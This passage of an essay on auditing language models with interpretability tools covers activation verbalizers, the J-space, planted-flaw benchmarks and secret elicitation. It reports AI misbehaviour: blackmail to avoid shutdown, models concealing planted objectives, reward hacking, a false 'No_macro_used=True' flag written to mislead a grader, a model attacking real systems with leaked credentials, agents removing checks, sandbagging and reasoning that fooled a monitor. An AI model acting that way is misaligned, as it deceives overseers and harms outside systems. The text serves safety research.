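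Explanations can also suggest questions that an auditor wouldn't have thought to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. An auditor with an activation oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's first language.

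### The J-space

Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), finds words for an activation by calculation, without training a verbalizer. For each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in the activation would change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The scores for an activation h are then

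word scores = U × J × h

apart from some rescaling, where U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final state into scores for the next token. The words with the highest scores are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

Each token in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction at each layer. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions (usually no more than 25), each scaled by a positive number. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

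Its experiments show that the model uses these directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" ranks high in the middle layers although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

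The researchers also built a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part usually held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part changed the answer on 28%, or 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space values fixed.

Researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180.

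The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The study doesn't measure how much of the model's computation happens outside the J-space, but the ablations give a better idea of what the model can do without it. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging sentiment barely changed.

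Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when it contains the relevant word. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model said that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A chatbot that had learned to encourage dependence as a routine habit might also do so without any telling word in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space.

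### Plausible details that aren't there

Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean royal records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the explanations' claims, and found that claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to reliably test any single claim.

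These checks apply to claims about the input, which the auditor can read directly. Auditors are more interested in claims about the model's goals or beliefs, and nobody knows whether the error rate for those claims is similar.

More training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that long training can worsen performance on some auditing tasks, though they also developed extensions that reduce false claims.

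Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor makes a single guess. For example, if an activation is a single number, one explanation might narrow it to −1 or 1, with equal chances, while another leaves a 75% chance of 0 and a 12.5% chance each of −2 and 2. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so training rewards the two explanations equally although they give different information. When Lek and colleagues rewarded explanations for distinguishing such cases, the explanations remained as useful for predicting behaviour, and unsupported details increased less.

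Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as a test at all. They argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, a verbalizer could write "wedding" for every activation about funerals and "funeral" for every activation about weddings. If the reconstructor learned the same code, it could rebuild these activations perfectly from false descriptions.

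Some evidence suggests that an explanation can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The explanations were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

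Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information doesn't depend much on the exact wording. But these tests wouldn't reveal a code in which "wedding" means "funeral", because the reconstructor could treat the French word for "wedding" as "funeral" too.

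The editing experiments are a better answer to this objection. In one, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

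In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers more common. These edits probably wouldn't have worked if the reconstructor had interpreted the words differently. The second result is fragile because the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the setup and didn't seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

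### From a sentence back to the activation

Neither an activation oracle nor a natural language autoencoder shows which part of the activation led to a given sentence in its output. So an auditor who reads that a chatbot "wants the user to stay" can't trace those words to a feature and ablate it.

Predictive concept decoders partly solve this, because every answer depends on a short list of concepts. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support, since a separate procedure wrote the labels. But the label also mentions full stops and future events, so the concept may not be specific to liability. Even if it is, its activity doesn't show that it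 caused the refusal.

A second case has stronger support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

The short list also loses information. On the prime-number questions, the decoder revealed the hint most often when Huang and colleagues removed the list and gave the decoder the whole activation. On one type of trick prompt, removing the list more than tripled the decoder's success.

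Users of the other verbalizers can follow up on what an explanation suggests by using a mechanistic method. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem.

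### What a description leaves out

The words from the J-space are single tokens, so a concept like "growing reliance on a chatbot" has no direction of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds directions for longer phrases and ranks the phrases by comparing their directions with the activation. As a control, it swaps in a different activation but keeps the same phrases, to check that the ranking depends on the activation.

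A model may be unable to put some information into words, even over several sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger may not be able to describe it even when mechanistic methods can detect it. They don't know whether their method would find such a trigger.

A verbalizer also describes only the activations it receives. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged fewer responses than the model itself openly identified as tests, apparently because they sampled 50 random tokens from responses of several thousand and often missed the relevant passage. The layer matters too. In a model with a planted flaw, autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned the flaw's root cause, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, so the researchers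 find it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Answers that come from the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. If a user writes "I have nobody else to talk to", a verbalizer could recover that sentence from the activation and infer that the user is lonely, even if the chatbot did not.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether verbalizers convey more than the input text by giving a language model only that text. The model did at least as well as the verbalizers on common tasks that require stating facts about the input. The study also describes a control in which one model rebuilds the text from the activation and another answers from the rebuilt text. If those answers are as good as the verbalizer's, the verbalizer may have conveyed nothing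 beyond the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on the tasks they used to track training.

A better test uses information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, then gave the models a prompt containing only a person's name. Activation oracles for models with public weights answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. In an earlier version of this test, similar verbalizers did not do significantly better than chance. The low scores may be partly due to the fine-tuned models, which correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

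Huang and colleagues gave Llama only the text "Hi." and added a direction for an unrelated concept, such as oceans, to its activations. Their decoder, which could not have inferred the concept from the text, named it much more often than either Llama or a similar verbalizer without the concept list.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added directions to Opus 4.6 that made it more or less inclined to treat a situation as a test. With the prompts unchanged, the rate of flagged responses rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. However, the model wrote new responses each time, so the text could have contained some clues.

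*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that this problem still makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that reconstructs the text well can perform as well as one that reads the model's own conclusions. An auditor can easily check for this by giving the transcript and the question to an ordinary language model. If that model also answers that the user is lonely, the verbalizer's answer is weak evidence that the chatbot had inferred this.

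## Audits that test whether tools reveal a hidden problem

If a verbalizer describes an ordinary chatbot as wanting its users to stay, an auditor can look for more evidence but has no known answer to check the description against. To create a known answer, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can test salience directly, because they know what the auditor needs to see. They can check whether a tool's output contains the flaw, whether the auditor notices it, and whether auditors with the tool do better than auditors without it. Loss recovered and similar scores measure only how much of a network's activity a tool captures.

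### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was based on *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

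People can play this game only once, since they can't forget the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave such agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. These agents found the root cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents with other tools. Earlier agents had needed the training data that caused the misalignment, but some of these agents succeeded without it. This should matter to an outside auditor, who may receive only the model. But all of these results concern one flaw, and a tool that suits it may do badly on others.

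### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B to compare tools on a wider range of flaws. One behaviour is very close to the dependence goal, since the model has a hidden goal of getting users attached and steers conversations towards an emotional connection. Other models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, invent citations about AI safety, or give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

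Four models learned each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and a system prompt identifies each of them as PRISM-4.

At first the models often confessed when asked. The researchers collected prompts that produced confessions and had another language model rewrite the replies without the confessions. They trained one model in each pair to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other to avoid the original confessions as well, which made it harder to audit.

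The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

Several of the tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message, where its training to keep a secret may not apply. With *text completion*, the model continues text outside the chat format. The researchers also tested *scaffolded* versions, in which a second language model writes a batch of varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. The tools that use the model's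 internals included an SAE, an activation oracle, and steering towards honesty or confession.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

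None of the five tools that used model internals did as well as the three scaffolded tools. The internal tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. On models with the stronger training, agents that used internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that only chatted.

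The hardest models were trained on conversations and also received the stronger training. Agents succeeded on them 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Testing only the easiest group could have made the tools look much better.

Agents reliably found the emotional-attachment behaviour just by chatting with the models, because it showed in their ordinary replies. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot is trying to make users dependent on it should therefore talk to it for a while before searching through a list of a million features.

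The SAE helped in some cases. One behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when a user mentions specific legislation. On an easy version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed it features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked the model about AI policy and noticed that the model's objections applied only to AI. The agent succeeded in 14 audits with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded tools.

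### Evidence the agent saw but didn't use

Some tools worked well when the researchers judged their output separately but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

The clearest example is a model that, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only returns the expected test answers. The agent saw a directly relevant SAE feature, labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. The label may have contributed to this, because it describes the kind of text that activates the feature rather than what the model does in response, so the agent still had to guess the flaw.

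To choose what the agent saw, the researchers ran each model on 50 general prompts, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and had a language model discard tokens whose features had no common theme. This method selects salient features without requiring a guess about the hidden problem. It removes noise, but the themes that remain may not be relevant to the problem.

The gap also affects behavioural evidence. One model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but agents misread it as flattery.

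A tool can also distract an agent from a method that works. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models claim misalignment they didn't have, so agents followed false leads. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments, people who could see inside the pricing model were worse at correcting its strangest mistake.

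In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The scaffolded version, which writes the prompts automatically, had the highest success rate. So part of the gap is due to the agent, which is a fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, a developer who reports that a tool "surfaces" a flaw has shown only that the evidence is available.

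### Secrets, with and without internals

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the output of a tool and asked it to guess a secret. This removed most of the choices an agent would make, including what to investigate, so the test comes closer to measuring the tool itself.

Researchers trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gives hints about a secret word, the second follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, and the third answers questions as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and had one guess at it, or five for the encoded instruction.

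One internal tool was the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final step to a middle layer to show which words are likely at that point. In an example from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study with secret words, "smile" became a likely word around layers 30 to 37 as the model gave hints, although the word never appeared in the model's output.

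Another tool was an SAE. To choose which features to show the guesser, Cywiński and colleagues scored each one by

average strength on this prompt × log(1 ÷ share of ordinary text on which it is active)

Suppose a punctuation feature has a strength of 5 and is active on half of all tokens, while a women's health feature has a strength of 2 and is active on one token in 10,000. With natural logarithms, the first scores about 3.5 and the second about 18.4. The score increases with both strength and rarity, which is reasonable when the secret is specific and rarely comes up.

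The researchers tried ordinary questions, where the replies contain clues, and direct demands for the secret, which the models usually refused. On ordinary questions, the internal tools improved the guesses in most cases. On direct demands, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Secret | Prefilling and user sampling | Logit lens and SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Little success | Little success |
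| Encoded instruction | Over 90% | Better than the reply alone, but below prefilling |
| User's gender | Over 90% | Better than the reply alone, but below prefilling |

The secret word was hard to extract because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word. Prefilling worked noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

Internal tools did worse on direct demands because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, in which case the secret may not be in the activations at all. This problem applies to audits generally. For example, a chatbot could deny having a goal of making users dependent on it without representing that goal, so an auditor who wants to read the goal from the chatbot's internals should probably record them while a lonely user is saying goodbye.

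Cywiński and colleagues also found that individual words from the model's middle layers helped the guesser more than written descriptions of SAE features. This may be specific to the secrets they tested, since a word or a gender fits in a single token, while a goal usually needs more than one.

### Two investigations without an answer key

Auditors investigating a real model have to check a tool's suggestions by some other method. Two cases from 2026 show how much the available checks matter.

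An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In the Russian example, the user had mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They also examined switches to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, the explanations mentioned the right language early, as they had with Russian, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

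The researchers then found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated responses. These examples are good evidence because they exist independently of the verbalizer. They don't prove that the faulty data caused every switch, and retraining the model without that data would test this more directly. An outside auditor without the training data might have suspected the same cause but would have needed the data to confirm it.

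The second case began in July 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests, apparently believing they were simulated. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it generally called all of this a simulation.

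In a longer assessment, Anthropic revised its July conclusion and said it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that the model was reckless.

Most of the evidence for this change came from behaviour. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real on only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned that route only when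 the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

The evidence from the model's internals supported the same conclusion but was much weaker. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It registered words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The natural language autoencoder was applied to 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), its explanations suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding reasoning did.

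This could mean the model had doubts it didn't express. But the verbalizer may only have been reflecting the outputs the model had recently read, most of which did look real.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. They found consistent signs in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) where the model had said its actions were harmless. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the explanation may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

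Anthropic had a control for an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents. It found the same signs in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack real targets and then carried on, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The verbalizer therefore doesn't produce "rationalisation" everywhere, but the innocent reading is still possible, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing.

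Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself. It says it puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It couldn't establish whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems, or find a single root cause in the training. To let outsiders check its findings, Anthropic published the transcript and signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to staff and more transcripts. The assessment came out before that investigation, so its conclusions are Anthropic's own.

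In a smaller example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and wrote "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations of its activations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. Anyone who reads the script can see that the statement is false, but the motive is the hardest part of the verbalizer's explanation to check because it doesn't appear in the script.

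### Whether planted flaws are a fair test

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, but a flaw that developed over months of varied training might not leave such traces. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in an earlier draft of their own work. They had trained the secret-word models only on conversations about the word, which made the internal tools look unrealistically effective, so they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

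Using several training methods is another partial control, and the differences between the four groups in AuditBench show why it is needed. The models are also trained not to confess, which makes some planted flaws harder to find than a natural flaw that nobody has tried to hide. But all these models are brief fine-tunes of existing ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

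The auditors also know that there is something to find. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates therefore don't show how often an agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. Suppose 1% of real models have a serious hidden flaw, and an auditing agent detects 58% of these flaws but also reports a flaw in 10% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 58 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 5.5% of the models it flagged would have a flaw.

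Researchers can reduce this problem by running their tools on models without the flaw. Cywiński and colleagues gave their guesser information from the original models, which hadn't been trained to keep the secret. This information didn't help and sometimes made the guesses worse, except that the original Llama could already partly decode the hidden instruction. This shows that the useful signal came from the planted secret, but it doesn't test whether an auditor can tell if there is a secret at all.

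The researchers investigating Mythos 5 had the same advantage, because they knew that something had gone wrong and which transcript to read. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

The best-supported objection is that auditors can do as well or better without access to a model's internals. Methods that use only the model's text inputs and outputs ranked first in both AuditBench and the comparison by Cywiński and colleagues. OpenAI describes auditor agents that repeatedly change a task and watch how the model responds. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such findings are also easier to show to others, because anyone can read what the model did.

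One reply is that the best of these methods need more access than a chat window gives. For prefilling and user sampling, the auditor has to control the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that show whose turn it is, and a commercial service may not allow this. That is still much less access than reading activations requires.

Some flaws don't show in a model's output. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Reading a model's written reasoning can also miss flaws. When Anthropic ran a new monitor that reads this reasoning on the Mythos 5 transcript, it missed the attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

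This may happen more often as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives that shift as one reason Anthropic's team now focuses on present-day safety work, and says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Most of the planted flaws in AuditBench can't test whether internal tools would help with such a model, because an auditor who asks the right question can see the behaviour in the reply.

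## What full coverage and selective methods each allow an auditor to conclude

When an auditor finds a hidden goal, other people can test the finding. When an auditor finds nothing, the developer will probably want to say that the model doesn't have the goal. If X is the goal of keeping users dependent, that conclusion needs an argument like this:

1. The explanation covers every mechanism in the model that could produce X.
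2. None of those mechanisms produces X.
3. So the model lacks X.

Selective methods don't establish that X is absent from a model. A pruned attribution graph, a list of the fifty strongest features and a comparison with last year's model all leave parts out on purpose, and X could be among those parts. Studying the selected parts more carefully supports only the claim that X is not in them.

Sometimes an auditor can establish the first premise without explaining any features, because the system's design rules everything else out. If a chatbot keeps no record of earlier conversations and its developer doesn't train on them, it can't be using what a user said last month. In a standard language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the end of a message can't affect how the model processes the beginning. But a chatbot's design doesn't confine a dependence goal to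 one place.

### The proposal to list every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of enumerative safety. The goal was to identify every feature in a model, so that researchers could make claims about all of them and eventually show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist.

Elhage and colleagues saw superposition as the main obstacle to full coverage, and their experiments produced it in small networks whose features were rarely active. They considered training models without superposition, extracting the features from an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at extraction, but they miss an unknown number of features.

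A full list of a model's features wouldn't show whether the model is harmless, as Elhage and colleagues recognised. A model that has learned about the world will represent deception because people write about it, so even a harmless model should have features for deception. The auditor needs to show that these features play no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells a user. This requires knowing how the features connect as well as what they are.

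Some people still hope for a complete view of a model's inner workings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the field's goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal them. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

### How much coverage each conclusion needs

Suppose researchers understand 97% of a network's parts, and a mechanism for X would use 20 parts. If they are equally likely to understand each part, and understanding one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that they understand all 20 is

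0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

The chance that they understand at least one is 1 − 0.03²⁰, which is as good as certain.

One suspicious part, such as a feature for lonely users that feeds into the choice of "stay", is a good reason for an auditor to look further. To clear the mechanism, the auditor has to know what all 20 parts do, because a part nobody understands may be the one that turns sympathy into advice to stop seeing friends. Researchers need to understand only 14% of the network to have a 95% chance of understanding at least one of the 20 parts, but they need to understand 99.7% of it to have the same chance of understanding all 20.

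Clearing a whole model is even harder. If it contains ten mechanisms of this size that share no parts, the chance of understanding all ten at 97% coverage is about 0.2%.

These figures depend on the gaps being scattered at random. If parts come in groups that researchers either understand or miss together, the results change:

| Where the gaps are | Chance of understanding all 20 parts | Chance of understanding at least one |
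|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 54% | Almost 100% |
| In groups of five | 89% | Almost 100% |
| In groups of 20, with the mechanism in one group | 97% | 97% |
| Concentrated in parts like these, with 10% understood | Almost 0% | 88% |

Clustering makes it more likely that researchers understand the whole mechanism, but it also creates a 3% chance that they understand none of it. The last row is the most worrying. If the parts that handle rare situations make up 1% of the network and researchers understand only a tenth of them, total coverage can still be 97%. Gaps in real explanations do seem to cluster, so an auditor needs to know where the missing 3% is. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes fail on mostly the same tokens, and error nodes dominated an attribution graph when a user wrote in scrambled spelling.

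### Parts that look harmless

An auditor who finds no dependence mechanism at 97% coverage could still have missed one. If a mechanism existed, the auditor would almost certainly have understood at least one of its parts, but might not have realised that the part belonged to the mechanism.

Neurons that seem harmless separately could be harmful in combination, according to Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects seems harmless, but combined with a neuron for socks it could be part of a plan to take over the world. An auditor who read the two labels separately would have no reason to investigate either neuron.

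We can add this to the calculation. Let c be the coverage and r the chance that an auditor who understands a part also recognises it as suspicious. If the 20 parts are independent, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − c × r)²⁰

| Coverage (c) | Chance of recognising a part (r) | Chance of missing the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 82% |
| 100% | 1% | 82% |
| 97% | 10% | 13% |
| 100% | 10% | 12% |
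| 97% | 20% | 1.3% |

Explaining the last 3% of the network makes almost no difference here, while raising the chance of recognition from 10% to 20% cuts misses by a factor of ten. An auditor who already has high coverage should probably spend the next month on salience if the gaps are scattered. If the gaps are concentrated in parts like these, the auditor should work on coverage first, because nobody can recognise a part that isn't in the explanation.

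A selective audit that finds nothing still provides some evidence, and researchers can estimate how much. Suppose 1% of models have a certain flaw, and an auditing method finds it 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did with planted flaws. If the method never raises a false alarm, a model in which it finds nothing has about a 0.4% chance of having the flaw. Three independent audits that all found nothing would lower this to below 0.1%. But three audits with the same tool are unlikely to be independent, because all three will miss any flaw the tool can't show. The 58% rate also applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

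### Whether to aim for full understanding

If an auditor needs much less coverage to suspect a model than to clear it, researchers might do better to look for problems and give up on explaining everything. The Google DeepMind team has moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They try to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choose the ones where their skills give them an advantage, and judge progress by empirical feedback.

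The best argument for this approach is that researchers can use a task to check whether they are succeeding. When a model has planted flaws, for example, they can count how many a method finds. A team that tries to explain an entire network could spend years improving its reconstruction scores and still not help an auditor.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by comparing two ways of fixing software. A programmer who prints a few values and guesses what went wrong learns a little from each run and can be misled. A programmer with a debugger can watch the program run, and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help as a debugger does when behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, for example when a model may be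 scheming.

He also argues that understanding is more likely to last. Future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it will stop working. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on success rates, because a method that finds 58% of flaws in today's models could find far fewer in next year's, and its users might get no warning. Some defenders of full understanding add that a mechanism would be harder to hide from an auditor who understood the whole network than from one who watched a few signals.

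Gao doesn't accept that ambitious work lacks feedback. He describes two demanding tests:

- **For features:** researchers explain when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanations are good, the model should perform as well as before.
- **For circuits:** researchers swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, a method called causal scrubbing, and check that performance holds up.

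He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. The zero scores also show how far the field is from establishing the first premise of the inference from absence.

Gao's evidence of progress is that his team's circuits are much smaller than earlier ones. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't cover the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also use a harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages from all the training text instead of averages from similar prompts. But they train new, sparser models for this, so the results don't yet explain the models that people use. Gao thinks researchers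 could extend the method to existing models, and he hopes they could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 by first building an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

One reader who replied to Gao argued that fully understanding a model is almost certainly infeasible. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the model without delegating to another system, the model contains too much detail. Even if the person could take as long as they liked and look up only the details relevant to one question, they would need all the detail again to be certain that no structure elsewhere in the model overturns their answer. The reader also considered a more modest aim, an answer much more reliable than a pragmatic method would give, though not certain. Backup heads and heads that push against the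 right answer make even this difficult, and the reader didn't see why such work should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic.

I find the second step of this argument the most convincing, because it applies to any claim that a model lacks something. It applies less to claims that something is present, which are the claims Gao's debugger usually helps with. A programmer who has found the faulty line doesn't need to prove that the rest of the program is correct. The reader still supports most of the research that Gao favours, partly because it may carry over to very different systems.

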